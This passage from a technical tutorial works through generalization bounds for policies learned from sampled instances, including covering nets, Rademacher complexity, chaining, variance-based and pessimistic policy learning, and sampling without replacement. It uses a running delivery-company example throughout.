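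Setting the derivative of the bound to zero gives a best radius of about d/(8nLt), where t is the deviation at the net points. In this example, the best radius is 0.00018 and gives a bound of 0.0732, almost the same as at a radius of 0.0001. The company can calculate this before it draws the sample, because the calculation does not depend on the scores.

With a uniform deviation bound of 0.074, the policy with the best sample average is within 0.147 of the best policy in Θ. Both figures are roughly three times those for a list of 1,000 policies, 0.023 and 0.046, because Θ contains infinitely many policies.

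*Instance-dependent Stochastic Lipschitz bandit* (2026) uses a simpler rule that matches the radius to the statistical uncertainty. Setting Lη = 1/√n gives a radius of 0.001 and a bound of 0.083 in the running example. This bound is only slightly larger than the optimised one, and it still shrinks like 1/√n up to a logarithmic factor.

This works because, with d parameters, the logarithm of the covering number grows only like d·log(1/η). For some much richer families of functions, the logarithm grows like a power η^(−b), and balancing the two terms gives a bound of order n^(−1/(2+b)). With b = 1, halving the bound takes eight times as many instances instead of four. For these families, nets at many scales give a tighter bound than a single net.

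### Every instance, and the expected gap

Suppose the company wants accurate scores for every policy on every instance, and makes m independent runs on each of the N instances. The union in step 2 now covers all pairs of a net point and an instance. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all θ in Θ and all N instances at once, the average over the m runs is within

√( (d·log(1 + 2R/η) + log(2N/δ)) / (2m) ) + 2Lη

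of f(θ, x), provided that the score of each run is L-Lipschitz in θ once its random inputs are fixed, and that all policies face the same inputs.

With m = 100 and η = 0.001, this is 0.69, compared with 0.26 for one policy. With m = 10,000 it is 0.087, only slightly more than the 0.083 for population averages at the same radius. The union over 20,000 instances adds log N ≈ 10 to the numerator, where the net already contributes 76. The guarantee is demanding because every instance needs its own 10,000 runs, which comes to 200 million runs per policy.

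*Online Generalized-Mean Welfare Maximization* (2026) uses a union bound of the same form. The net is a lattice of utility vectors, and the proof takes the union bound over the lattice points, then the coordinates of the vector, then the time steps.

For the expected gap, we take expected values in step 3. The expected value of the largest gap on a list of M policies is at most √(log(2M)/(2n)), so

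E[G] ≤ √( (d·log(1 + 2R/η) + log 2) / (2n) ) + 2Lη.

With η = 0.0001 this is 0.0726, only 0.001 below the bound that holds with 95% probability. When the net is large, requiring higher confidence raises the bound only slightly. A failure probability of one in a million would raise it to 0.077.

Tail integration also works here, using Lemma 19 of *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026). The lemma covers a class of reward functions with a net of M points of radius ε. For every u > 0, the largest deviation exceeds u + 4ε with probability at most 2M times an exponential in −u². The 4ε term appears because a change of ε in the reward can change the loss by 2ε. The observations don't have to be independent, since the proof uses a concentration inequality for martingales (sequences in which each new error has expected value 0 given the past).

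By the same argument as for a finite list, if the company chooses the policy with the best sample average, it loses at most about 0.072 on average, and at most 0.147 with probability at least 95%.

### A million parameters

The number of parameters, d, multiplies the logarithm in the bound, so the bound grows like √(d/n). With n = 10,000 and η = 0.0001, the bound is 0.074 for 10 parameters, 0.22 for 100 and 0.71 for 1,000. It passes 1 at about 2,000 parameters.

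Now suppose the company replaces its ten weights by a neural network with d = 1,000,000, and nothing else changes. The bound becomes

√( (1,000,000 × 9.9 + 3.7) / 20,000 ) + 0.002 ≈ 22.

Since performance lies between 0 and 1, the gap can never exceed 1, and the bound is vacuous. Even with the best radius, about 0.1, the bound is still 14.

With enough data, the bound would become informative. At η = 0.0001, it falls below 1 at about 5 million instances, reaches 0.1 at about 500 million, and matches the ten-weight policy's 0.074 at about 960 million. The company's 40 depots produce 40 instances a day, so collecting even 5 million would take more than 340 years.

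If the company cares only about its archive, these sample sizes are also needlessly large. Drawing 5 million times with replacement from 20,000 instances uses each one about 250 times on average, whereas a single pass over the archive gives F(θ) exactly if runs are deterministic. The theorem assumes independent draws and doesn't use the finite size of the population. Bounds for sampling without replacement can use it.

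The dimension d includes only parameters chosen using the sample. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) covers a space of k hyperparameters (settings that control training), not the weights that training produces. The trained models are then scored on a separate validation set. If the space has diameter R and the net has radius r, the net needs at most (3R/r)^k points, however many weights the model has.

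Suppose the company trains its million weights on half of the sample and uses the other 5,000 instances to tune three hyperparameters. If the hyperparameters lie in the unit ball and L is still 10, the bound at η = 0.0001 is 0.060. This guarantees a good choice of hyperparameters, given the first half of the data, but does not compare the result with the best of all possible weights. The paper also assumes that the trained weights change smoothly with the hyperparameters, which the bound requires. A training process that can settle on quite different solutions may well violate this assumption.

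### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

The same three steps appear in many proofs from 2026. The sources of L differ, and so do the radii.

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, assume a Lipschitz constant L. Their method adds a shaping term to the training rewards without changing the ranking of policies. The term has p parameters, which the method fits to N sampled episodes. A net of radius ρ covers a Euclidean ball of these parameters, of radius R, with at most (3R/ρ)^p points. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, plus an error of 2Lρ for extending the bound from the net to the whole ball, then give an error of order √((p·log N + log(1/δ))/N).

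They assume directly that the sample average is Lipschitz. For the population average, they cite an assumption that bounds how fast the gradient changes, but the proof needs a bound on the gradient itself. On a bounded ball, the first bound implies the second with a different constant, so the rate is unchanged.

Liu and colleagues choose the radius ρ = 1/√N. This is fine for deriving the rate, which treats L as a constant, but it can be a poor choice for computing a numerical bound. In the running example, it gives η = 0.01 and a bound of 0.253, most of which comes from extending the bound from the net to the rest of the parameter space.

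In *Adaptive Mean Estimation by In-Context Learning*, Eppert, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) derive L instead. They train a small transformer (the kind of neural network used in language models) on m simulated tasks. In each task, the model estimates the centre of a set of numbers without knowing what kind of distribution they came from. One version uses two gates to weight two candidate estimators.

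The net covers pairs of gate vectors, each in a d-dimensional ball, so the exponent is 2d. The proof measures the distance between the resulting functions by their largest difference over all tasks, and bounds it using the Euclidean distance between the gates. Each gate passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with slope at most 1/4. This slope bound and limits on the size of the inputs give the Lipschitz constant. Normally distributed data have no such limits, so Eppert and colleagues restrict the argument to tasks where the limits hold and show that the remaining tasks contribute almost nothing.

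They use a much finer net than Liu and colleagues do, with a transfer error of order 1/m. In the running example, the equivalent choice is Lη = 1/n, or η = 0.00001, which gives a bound of 0.079.

*Compressing Value Predictions for Learning-Augmented Metrical Task Systems* (2026) derives L from the definition of the loss. The method learns a table of values for the states of a system at each of τ times, and the loss is the largest error minus the smallest. If every entry changes by at most a, the loss changes by at most 2a, so L = 2 when the distance between tables is the largest difference in any entry.

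With this distance, the proof can build a net without a volume argument by dividing the space of tables into cubes of side a = ε/16 and picking one table from each. For k states and values between −D and D, the net has at most (1 + 32D/ε)^(k−1) tables. The proof then applies a union bound over the tables and the τ times, which is valid even if events within an episode depend on each other.

For smooth policies, we can often find L by differentiating. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* bounds the change in a policy's action probabilities by taking derivatives along the straight line between two parameter vectors. One smooth policy chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(⟨φ, θ⟩), where φ is the option's feature vector, of length at most 1, and ⟨φ, θ⟩ is the sum of the features weighted by θ. Moving θ by a small distance s changes the probabilities by at most s in total and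 the expected score by at most s/2, so L is 1/2 for a single decision. Over many decisions, the changes can accumulate, and L may be much larger.

### Where the bound is loose

At η = 0.0001, net points within 0.0002 of each other differ by at most 0.002 in performance on any instance, so a union bound over them is loose, as it is for nearly identical policies on a finite list. Using nets at many scales removes some of this slack, but three other kinds remain.

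The net covers the parameter space, in which different parameters may give the same policy. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, measure how much this matters for neural networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Doubling all the weights that lead into a unit and halving those that lead out leaves the network's output unchanged. So does swapping two units in the same layer together with their weights.

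For a network with S parameters and H hidden units, the usual covering number grows like ε^(−S) as the radius ε shrinks. Deng and colleagues reduce the exponent to S − H, because each unit has one free scaling factor. They also divide the count by the number of ways to reorder the units within their layers. A matching lower bound shows that S − H is the correct exponent for each fixed architecture with at least two units per hidden layer.

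Exact duplicates account for little of the looseness in the bound on the uniform gap. A network with 10 inputs, one layer of 128 units and one output has 1,537 parameters. With η = 0.0001, as in the running example, each parameter adds 9.9 to the logarithm of the count, for a total of about 15,200. Removing 128 dimensions and dividing by the 128! orderings reduces this to about 13,500, if we ignore the constants in the theorem. The bound on G then falls only from 0.87 to 0.82.

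Other families have proportionally more duplicates. In an example by Liu and colleagues, two actions lead to the same next state, with rewards r₁ and r₂ between 0 and 1. Only the difference r₁ − r₂ affects which policy is better, so it is enough to cover the interval from −1 to 1 instead of the square of possible reward pairs. At a resolution of 0.01, this reduces the number of cells from about 10,000 to 200.

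Near-duplicates probably matter more in large models. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang et al., 2026) studies language models that train on their own judgements of their answers. For a class of policies of the exponential form above, with θ in a ball of radius B, its error bound contains the factor (d·log(nB/(dρ)))^(3/2), where ρ is the failure probability. The paper calls the dependence on d overly conservative for modern high-dimensional models. If the variance of the features falls exponentially from one direction to the next, most directions hardly affect the policy, and an effective dimension of order log n can replace d. For n = 10,000, log n is about 9, while d could be a million.

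A million parameters would then add roughly as much to the bound as ten, apart from constants. This depends on the assumption about the features. Fu and colleagues cite evidence of rapid decay in pretrained language models, but their theorem covers only this simple class of policies, not full transformers. Applying the result to a routing network would require checking the decay there.

L is also a worst case, so a single instance on which performance changes steeply in one corner of Θ determines L for the whole space. A weaker condition would suffice for the proof, because step 3 only needs the two averages to change slowly. In low dimensions, using the worst case has little effect on the bound. If L were 1 instead of 10, the best bound in the running example would fall from 0.073 to 0.064, and if L were 1,000, it would rise to 0.088. The effect is small because a larger L requires a proportionally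 smaller radius, which raises the bound only through the logarithm of the radius. If performance jumps as the parameters vary, however, no finite L exists and the theorem does not apply.

The net also covers parameters that training never reaches. If the company starts from a known heuristic and training always stays within 0.1 of it, the net only needs to cover a ball of radius 0.1 around that heuristic, and the bound at η = 0.0001 falls from 0.074 to 0.065.

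The company has to know the radius of this ball before it sees the data. *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives such a radius from the training algorithm. The algorithm caps its estimates of future reward, so each training step can move the parameters only a limited distance. Adding up these distances gives the radius of a ball that contains every policy the algorithm can produce. Alternatively, the company could fix a list of balls around its starting point, with radii 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and give each a share of δ. The bound for the smallest ball that contains θ̂ would then be valid, though its logarithm would be slightly larger.

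With a million parameters, shrinking the ball helps only if its radius becomes tiny. At a radius of 0.1, the bound is still 19.5. At a radius of 0.001, the starting point alone is a net, and the bound is 0.014 + 0.02 = 0.034 for any number of parameters. But no policy in that ball can outperform the starting point by more than LR = 0.01. In general, a one-point net gives a bound of 2LR + 0.014, while training can gain at most LR. Any net with a noticeably smaller radius than the ball has so many points that the bound is vacuous. So with a million parameters and 10,000 instances, the bound is always more than twice the largest possible gain from training.

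## Rademacher sums and bounds that depend on the sample

A net in the parameter space does not depend on the sample, so it counts two distant parameter vectors separately even if they give equal scores on all 10,000 sampled instances. To count policies by their scores on the sample, we need a bound that does not involve F(θ), an average over the whole population. Symmetrization removes F(θ) by comparing the sample with a second one, then replacing that comparison with a sum of scores with random signs.

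### Symmetrization

Let X′₁, …, X′ₙ be a second sample, independent of the first and with the same distribution, and let F′ₙ(θ) be the average performance of θ on it. This second sample exists only in the proof, and the lecture notes *Rademacher complexity* call it a ghost sample.

1. *Replace the expectation.* F(θ) is the expected value of F′ₙ(θ). So for a given first sample, Fₙ(θ) − F(θ) is the expected value of Fₙ(θ) − F′ₙ(θ) over the second. The largest absolute value of an expectation is at most the expectation of the largest absolute value, which gives

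   E[G] ≤ E[ sup |Fₙ(θ) − F′ₙ(θ)| ].

2. *Insert random signs.* The i-th pair of instances contributes f(θ, Xᵢ) − f(θ, X′ᵢ) to the difference. Swapping Xᵢ and X′ᵢ reverses the sign of this contribution for every θ at once. The swap does not change any probabilities, because Xᵢ and X′ᵢ are independent draws from the same distribution. We can therefore toss a fair coin for each i and swap the pair if it lands tails. Writing σᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails, we get

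   E[ sup |Fₙ(θ) − F′ₙ(θ)| ] = E[ sup |(1/n) · Σ σᵢ (f(θ, Xᵢ) − f(θ, X′ᵢ))| ].

3. *Separate the samples.* By the triangle inequality, the right-hand side is at most the sum of two terms, one for each sample. The two terms are equal, because the samples have the same distribution and reversing all the signs makes no difference.

Together, these steps give

E[G] ≤ 2 · E[ sup |(1/n) · (σ₁ f(θ, X₁) + … + σₙ f(θ, Xₙ))| ].

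The expected value on the right is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best policy in the class can match random signs. In Seldin's birthday example, some table is right on exactly those students whose sign is +1, so the complexity is about 1/2 and the bound on the gap is about 1, which is vacuous. If a class cannot match random signs, its complexity is small and its sample averages are reliable.

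### The tail of a Rademacher sum

Let a₁, …, aₙ be fixed numbers and let Z = a₁σ₁ + … + aₙσₙ. For every t > 0,

P(|Z| > t) ≤ 2 · exp( −t² / (2 · Σ aᵢ²) ).

The proof uses exponential moments, as does the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. For a single term, E[exp(saσ)] is the average of exp(sa) and exp(−sa). The power series of this average has terms (sa)^(2k)/(2k)!, and the power series of exp(s²a²/2) has terms (sa)^(2k)/(2^k · k!). Since (2k)! is at least 2^k · k!, each term of the first series is at most the matching term of the second, so E[exp(saσ)] ≤ exp(s²a²/2).

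The signs are independent, so the exponential moments multiply, and E[exp(sZ)] ≤ exp(s² · Σaᵢ²/2). By Markov's inequality, P(Z > t) ≤ exp(s² · Σaᵢ²/2 − st) for every s > 0. This bound is smallest at s = t/Σaᵢ², where it equals exp(−t²/(2·Σaᵢ²)). Since −Z has the same distribution as Z, P(|Z| > t) ≤ 2·exp(−t²/(2·Σaᵢ²)).

This inequality requires fixed coefficients, but the scores f(θ, Xᵢ) depend on a random sample. We therefore condition on the sampled instances, so that for each θ the scores are fixed numbers and only the signs are random. The signs are independent of the instances, so conditioning does not change their distribution. The tail bound then applies with aᵢ = f(θ, Xᵢ), and the calculation no longer involves any unknown features of the population.

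The bound is also tighter when the scores are smaller. If a policy scores 1 on all 10,000 instances, Σaᵢ² is 10,000, and with 95% probability the signed average is at most 0.027 in absolute value. If it scores 1 on only 100 instances and 0 on the rest, the bound falls to 0.0027.

### Massart's bound for a finite list

For a list of M policies, let c² be the largest mean squared score of any policy on the sample. Each signed average then has an exponential moment of at most exp(s²c²/(2n)), and so does its negative. The argument that bounded the expected gap on a finite list, with Jensen's inequality and a sum over 2M exponentials, now limits the expected value of the largest absolute signed average to log(2M)/s + sc²/(2n). Choosing the best s gives Massart's bound:

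E[ max over j of |(1/n) · Σ σᵢ f(θⱼ, Xᵢ)| ] ≤ c · √( 2·log(2M) / n ).

The expectation here is over the signs only. *Online Algorithms for Repeated Optimal Stopping* (Harada, Kawase and Sumita, 2025) states the bound in this form, with 2M. The notes on *Rademacher complexity* have M instead, because they omit the absolute value and bound one direction at a time.

Scores are at most 1, so c is at most 1. For 1,000 policies and 10,000 instances, Massart's bound is 0.039, and symmetrization doubles it to 0.078. The direct union bound on the same expected gap was 0.0195, exactly a quarter as large.

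We can easily avoid half of the loss by subtracting 1/2 from every score before multiplying by the random signs. Without this step, a score between 0 and 1 becomes a number between −1 and 1, so its range doubles. The subtraction lowers both Fₙ(θ) and F(θ) by 1/2, which leaves the gap between them unchanged, but c is now at most 1/2 and the bound drops to 0.039. The remaining factor of 2 comes from symmetrization itself.

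The notes on *Rademacher complexity* make the same comparison for the loss from choosing the policy with the best sample average, and find the same rate with a worse constant. For 1,000 policies, their formulas give a bound of 0.176, compared with 0.046 from the direct argument. The company therefore has no reason to use random signs for a short list of policies fixed in advance.

### From the expected gap to high probability

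Symmetrization bounds only the expected gap. McDiarmid's inequality turns this into a bound that holds with high probability. Suppose a function of n independent variables changes by at most cᵢ when only the i-th variable changes. Then it exceeds its expected value by more than t with probability at most

exp( −2t² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²) ).

To prove it, we reveal the variables one at a time and update the expected value of the function after each one. The i-th change in this expected value has mean 0 given the variables already revealed, and it lies in an interval of length at most cᵢ. Hoeffding's lemma then bounds its exponential moment by exp(s²cᵢ²/8). Multiplying these factors and applying Markov's inequality gives the result, as it did for a sum.

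Replacing one sampled instance changes each Fₙ(θ) by at most 1/n, so it also changes G by at most 1/n. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

G ≤ E[G] + √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

In the running example the extra term is 0.012, regardless of how many policies the class contains. For the list of 1,000 policies, adding it to the direct bound on the expected gap gives 0.032, which is close to the 0.023 from the union bound and far below the 0.39 that Markov's inequality gave from the expected value alone.

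If we average over the signs but keep the sample fixed, we get the empirical Rademacher complexity, which the company can estimate from its own data. This quantity also concentrates, because replacing one instance changes it by at most 1/n. Applying McDiarmid's inequality twice, each time with failure probability δ/2, shows that G is at most twice the empirical complexity plus 3·√(log(2/δ)/(2n)). The last term is 0.041 here, so measuring the complexity on the sample adds about 0.03 to the bound compared with knowing its expected value.

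### Counting only what differs on the sample

In return, M in Massart's bound can be the number of distinct lists of scores (f(θ, X₁), …, f(θ, Xₙ)), because policies that agree on every sampled instance have the same signed average. The company can merge policies after seeing which ones agree because the random signs are independent of the sample, whereas the plain union bound requires the list of policies to be fixed before the sample is drawn.

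For the list with 1,000 copies of one policy, M is 1, and the symmetrized bound on the expected gap falls from 0.039 to 0.012. The direct bound remains 0.0195 unless someone notices the duplicates in advance. But for a finite list, the factor of 2 from symmetrization loosens the bound so much that, with 1,000 policies, it beats the direct bound only if at most three of them are distinct on the sample.

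The advantage is much greater for infinite classes. Harada and colleagues study stopping problems, in which, for example, a firm receives offers one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. Suppose the firm has records of 10,000 rounds of ten offers each. An arbitrary rule could stop at any of the ten offers, or at none, in each past round, so up to 11^10,000 different behaviours are possible. The logarithm of this number is about 24,000, which gives a vacuous bound of 2.2.

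Suppose the class contains only rules that accept the i-th offer if it exceeds a threshold θᵢ. If the recorded offers are all different, moving θᵢ changes a rule's decisions on them only when it passes one of the 10,000 offers recorded at position i. Each threshold therefore has 10,001 distinguishable positions, and the ten thresholds give at most 10,001^10 behaviours. The logarithm of this number is 92, and the bound on the expected gap is 0.136. The net theorem does not apply to these rules, because their performance jumps as the thresholds move.

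Sometimes we can bound the complexity without counting anything. Suppose performance depends on θ only through a weighted sum of an instance's features, f(θ, x) = g(⟨θ, φ(x)⟩), where φ(x) has length at most 1 and the curve g has slope at most L = 10. The notes on *Rademacher complexity* state that applying such a curve multiplies the complexity by at most L, provided the complexity is defined without absolute values. The largest value of (1/n)·Σσᵢ⟨θ, φ(Xᵢ)⟩ over θ in the unit ball is the length of the vector (1/n)·Σσᵢφ(Xᵢ). When we square this length and average over the signs, the cross terms vanish, leaving (1/n²)·Σ|φ(Xᵢ)|², which is at most 1/n. The average length is therefore at most 1/√n, and the complexity is at most L/√n = 0.1.

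Doubling this and applying McDiarmid's inequality in both directions gives G ≤ 0.2 + 0.014 = 0.214 with 95% probability. For ten parameters, this is worse than the 0.074 from a single net. But the calculation does not depend on the number of parameters, so the bound is still 0.214 for a million, where the best net gave 14. The bound is also smaller if most instances have short feature vectors. If the mean squared length over the archive is 0.04, the bound is 0.054. The company's routing rule compares many weighted sums on each instance, so this calculation does not cover it.

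### Chaining

The single-net proof allows for a full-size deviation at every net point, even though neighbouring points have almost equal scores. Chaining uses this similarity by linking each policy to a common starting point through successively finer nets.

Let the distance between two policies be the root mean square difference of their scores on the sample, and let N(r) be the covering number at radius r. For each θ, a chain starts at the all-zero list of scores and moves to the point closest to θ in each of a series of nets with radius 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The signed average of θ is the sum of the signed averages of the differences between consecutive points in the chain.

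At step k, both ends of the link are close to θ. One is within 2^(−k) of it and the other within twice that, so the link has length at most 3·2^(−k). There are at most N(2^(−k))² possible links at this step. By Massart's bound, the expected value of the largest signed average over all of them is at most

6 · 2^(−k) · √( log(2N(2^(−k))) / n ).

As k grows, the number of links increases but their length halves each time. If N(r) grows like a power of 1/r, its logarithm grows only in proportion to k, and the sum over all steps is finite. Comparing this sum with an integral gives Dudley's entropy integral:

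Rademacher complexity on the sample ≤ (12/√n) · ∫₀¹ √( log(2N(r)) ) dr.

Chaining removes the transfer cost 2Lη, since the links continue until they reach θ. With a single net, the best radius shrinks as n grows, so the bound is of order √(d·log(n)/n). Chaining also removes the logarithm, which gives a bound of order √(d/n).

For the much richer classes whose log N(r) grows like r^(−b), chaining improves the rate itself. If b is below 2, the integral is finite and the bound is of order 1/√n, while a single net gives a bound of order n^(−1/(2+b)). If b is 2 or more, the integral diverges near 0, so the chain has to stop at a positive radius.

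In the running example, however, the larger constants outweigh the benefit of removing the logarithm. A net of radius r/L for the parameters gives a net of radius r for the scores, so N(r) ≤ (1 + 20/r)^10, and the integral is about 6.4. Multiplying by 12/√n and doubling for symmetrization gives a vacuous bound of 1.5 on the expected gap, compared with 0.073 from the single net.

We can tighten the calculation by subtracting 1/2 from all the scores and ending the integral at 1/4, the upper limit the derivation then requires. The result is 0.44, still six times the bound from the single net. Chaining offers little benefit here because even the net at r = 1/4 may need about 10^19 points. The logarithm of this number is 44, compared with 99 for the fine net at η = 0.0001. Replacing 99 by 44 under the square root would reduce the bound by only a third, while the constant 24 increases it by a much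 larger factor. With these constants, the single net gives the better bound until n exceeds 10^300.

Proofs for policy classes often use chaining to find the rate and leave the constants unspecified. Chen and You (2026), in *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments*, study rules that choose a whole arrangement, such as a seating chart for a school class. A rule with d coefficients scores the possible pairs of deskmates and selects the chart with the highest total score. To bound the sampling error, Chen and You symmetrize, condition on the sample, bound the covering numbers and apply the entropy integral. For C classrooms with at most K possible charts each, the error is of order √(d·log(eK)/C), multiplied by the largest possible average outcome.

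Chen and You's application has 182 classrooms and, for one of its objectives, three coefficients. If no class had more than 20 pupils, K would be about 650 million and the square root would be 0.59, before it is multiplied by an unspecified constant. They choose the coefficients from a finite grid, so the plain union bound also applies to their sampling error. For a grid of 1,000 settings, it would give 0.29 in the same units, with no unknown constant.

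### Variance instead of range

To use Bernstein's inequality, the company has to know a limit on the variance. An empirical Bernstein inequality, which Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, uses the variance measured on the sample instead. With a union over M policies, it bounds every policy's gap by

√( 2·V·log(4M/δ) / n ) + 7·log(4M/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where V is that policy's own sample variance. For 1,000 policies, a policy with V = 0.04 gets a bound of 0.012, about half of the 0.023 from Hoeffding's inequality.

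For infinite classes, we can apply the same idea to part of the class. The trained policy probably performs nearly as well as the best one, so the complexity of policies far from the best should not matter. Duan, Jin and Li (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use local Rademacher complexity, which covers only the functions whose error is at most r. They then solve for the r that equals a bound on the complexity of this smaller set. If that bound is √(rd/n), the solution is r = d/n. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, this is 0.001, compared with 0.032 for √(d/n), ignoring constants.

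The faster rate requires functions with nearly optimal averages to have nearly the same values on most instances, so that the variance of their differences is small. Squared prediction errors have this property under standard conditions, but routing rules may not. Two rules can have equal average performance because one does better in the city and the other in the country, and then the variance of their difference stays large.

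### Treatment assignment from past records

The variance matters most when scores can be very large. Suppose the delivery company wants a rule for which customers to telephone before a delivery. Its records show each customer's outcome with a call or without one, but not both. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2018) gives a method for learning such rules, which economists call treatment-assignment policies.

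For each customer, the method calculates a score Γ that estimates the benefit of a call. It starts from a predicted benefit and adds a correction for the prediction error, which is the difference between the actual and the predicted outcome. The correction divides this error by the probability of the dispatcher's choice to call or not call. If the dispatcher had a 1% chance of calling a customer and did call, the correction multiplies the error by 100. Training then picks the policy π with the highest average score, counting +Γ for customers the policy would call and −Γ for the others.

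A bound based on the range depends on the size of these scores but not on how rare they are. According to Athey and Wager, an earlier bound by Kitagawa and Tetenov is proportional to M/κ, where M is the largest possible outcome and κ the smallest probability of either treatment. Athey and Wager replace this factor with the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose outcomes lie between −1 and 1, prediction errors have variance 0.25, calls have almost no effect, and the dispatcher called nine-tenths of customers with probability 1/2 and the rest with probability 1%. Then M/κ is 100, while the root mean square of the scores is only 1.9.

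For large enough n, the theorem bounds the expected loss relative to the best policy in the class by

C · √( d · S* · (1 + ⌊log₄(S/S*)⌋) / n ).

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of customers for whom the class contains every pattern of calling and not calling. S is the mean squared score, S* is the smallest variance of the signed score ±Γ under any policy in the class, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Unless the benefits are very large compared with the noise, S is less than 4S* and the logarithm rounds down to 0.

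Chaining gives this result with a suitable distance between policies. To calculate the distance, Athey and Wager add up the squared scores of the customers on whom two policies disagree, divide by the total for all customers, and take the square root. Disagreement about one customer with a huge score therefore counts for more than disagreement about many customers with small ones.

The covering numbers for this distance still depend only on the VC dimension. If we build a new sample that contains each customer in proportion to their squared score, the share of this sample on which two policies disagree equals the squared distance, up to rounding. The usual covering bound for a class of VC dimension d holds for any sample of customers, so it holds for this one. Earlier variance-dependent bounds contain an extra factor of √log n, about 3 for 10,000 customers, which chaining removes.

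Athey and Wager use Talagrand's inequality, whose main term depends on the largest variance of any policy in the class. McDiarmid's inequality does not help here because replacing one customer could change the average a lot. For scores between 0 and 1 with variance 0.04, the main term in Talagrand's inequality would be 0.005, compared with 0.012 from McDiarmid's. Athey and Wager first apply the bound to the whole class to show that the trained policy is nearly always close to the best. They then apply it only to policies close to the best, where the variance is smaller.

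The method estimates the predictions and probabilities inside Γ for each customer from the parts of the data that exclude that customer. The resulting error provably shrinks faster than 1/√n for all policies at once, provided that the two kinds of estimates together improve fast enough.

No method can do much better in the worst case. Athey and Wager prove that when the benefits of treatment are of order 1/√n, every method has an expected loss of at least about 0.33·√(S·d/n) on some population. The upper bound differs only in its constant, which is large. Their proof gives a constant of 122 for the Rademacher complexity when d grows with n. With d = 10, n = 10,000 and a variance of 1, the bound on the complexity would be 3.9 before symmetrization doubles it. The theorem shows how the loss depends on the variance, the class and the number of customers, but its bound is too large for the company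 to use.

Athey and Wager also tested the method on records of 19,170 people in a Californian job-training programme. They learned small decision trees that assign people to training and used cross-validation to estimate the improvement over random assignment. The estimated improvement in quarterly income after costs was $98 with their scores and $73 with scores that only weight by probability. Each estimate has a standard error of $26, so the difference between them is suggestive at best.

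### When some decisions are rare in the data

The theorem still requires overlap, meaning that every customer had a fixed minimum chance of being called and of not being called. It therefore does not apply to records from a dispatcher who never called certain customers. Overlap is necessary for estimating the value of every policy in the class, but the company only needs to find a good policy.

Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, weaken the condition by changing what training maximises. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy and V̂(π) its estimate, and let B(π) be a bound on the estimation error that holds for all policies at once. B(π) is large for policies that often choose decisions which are rare in the data. Their method, pessimistic policy learning, picks the policy π̂ with the highest V̂(π) − B(π). If π⋆ is the best policy, then

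V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − B(π̂) ≥ V̂(π⋆) − B(π⋆) ≥ V(π⋆) − 2B(π⋆).

This is the 2ε argument with a separate error bound for each policy, and only the best policy's error bound remains in the final result. Suppose policy A has an estimated value of 0.70 with an error of up to 0.25, and policy B has an estimated value of 0.62 with an error of up to 0.02. Ordinary training picks A, whose true value could be as low as 0.45. The pessimistic method picks B, which is worth at least 0.60. If B is the best policy, A's large error bound does not weaken the guarantee.

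The method needs a bound B(π) that adapts to each policy and holds uniformly over all of them. Jin and colleagues obtain one by extending the empirical Bernstein inequality to unbounded scores, including data from experiments that change their probabilities as they run. The resulting loss is at most on the order of a complexity term times the estimated standard error of V̂(π⋆). They also prove a matching lower bound, so learning remains hard when the best decisions are rare in the data.

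The result of Jin and colleagues also assumes that the company knows the probabilities with which the dispatcher made past decisions. This is realistic if the decisions came from a randomised experiment or a computer program, but not if a person made them by judgement. When the probabilities are unknown, Jin and colleagues regard overlap for all decisions as essential, because without it the error in estimating the probabilities could not be controlled.

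Recent work often keeps the stronger condition even when the probabilities are known. *Nonparametric Bayesian Policy Learning* (Ye, 2026) assumes that the probabilities stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1 for everyone, but it allows unbounded outcomes as long as a moment slightly higher than the second is finite.

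## Sampling without replacement from a finite population

When the company samples without replacement, the uniform gap is zero at n = N if runs are deterministic (assumed from here on). Bounds for independent draws do not reflect this. At n = N = 20,000, the net theorem still allows a gap of 0.053. Its proof must also be changed, because the draws are now dependent.

### The sample and the remaining instances

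Let F_rest(θ) be the average performance of θ on the N − n instances outside the sample. The total performance on the archive is the sum of the totals for the two parts:

N · F(θ) = n · Fₙ(θ) + (N − n) · F_rest(θ).

Subtracting both sides from N · Fₙ(θ) and dividing by N gives

Fₙ(θ) − F(θ) = ((N − n)/N) · (Fₙ(θ) − F_rest(θ)).

This identity is deterministic, so it holds for every sample and every θ, including the trained policy θ̂. In the running example, the factor is 1/2, so a trained policy that averages 0.80 on its sample and 0.70 on the rest of the archive has a population average of 0.75.

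Both averages on the right lie between 0 and 1, so G cannot exceed 1 − n/N. When the company samples half of its archive, any bound of 0.5 or more is vacuous.

Much of the literature concerns Fₙ − F_rest, because transductive learning aims to do well on the remaining instances, which the learner can inspect in advance. *Explicit Learning Curves for Transduction and Application to Clustering and Compression Algorithms* (Derbeko, El-Yaniv and Meir, 2011) uses the identity to convert a bound on one difference into a bound on the other.

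### Hoeffding's comparison

Hoeffding's 1963 paper also compares the two ways of sampling. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be scores drawn without replacement from a fixed list, and X₁, …, Xₙ scores drawn with replacement from the same list. For every continuous convex function φ,

E[φ(Z₁ + … + Zₙ)] ≤ E[φ(X₁ + … + Xₙ)].

To see why, we can build the second sample from the first. We choose at random which of the n draws will repeat one another, using the probabilities for draws with replacement. We then assign each set of matching draws, which may be a single draw, a different instance picked at random from the first sample. The result has the distribution of n draws with replacement. Given the first sample, each Xⱼ is equally likely to be any of the Zᵢ, so the expected value of X₁ + … + Xₙ is Z₁ + … + Zₙ. The claim then follows from Jensen's inequality.

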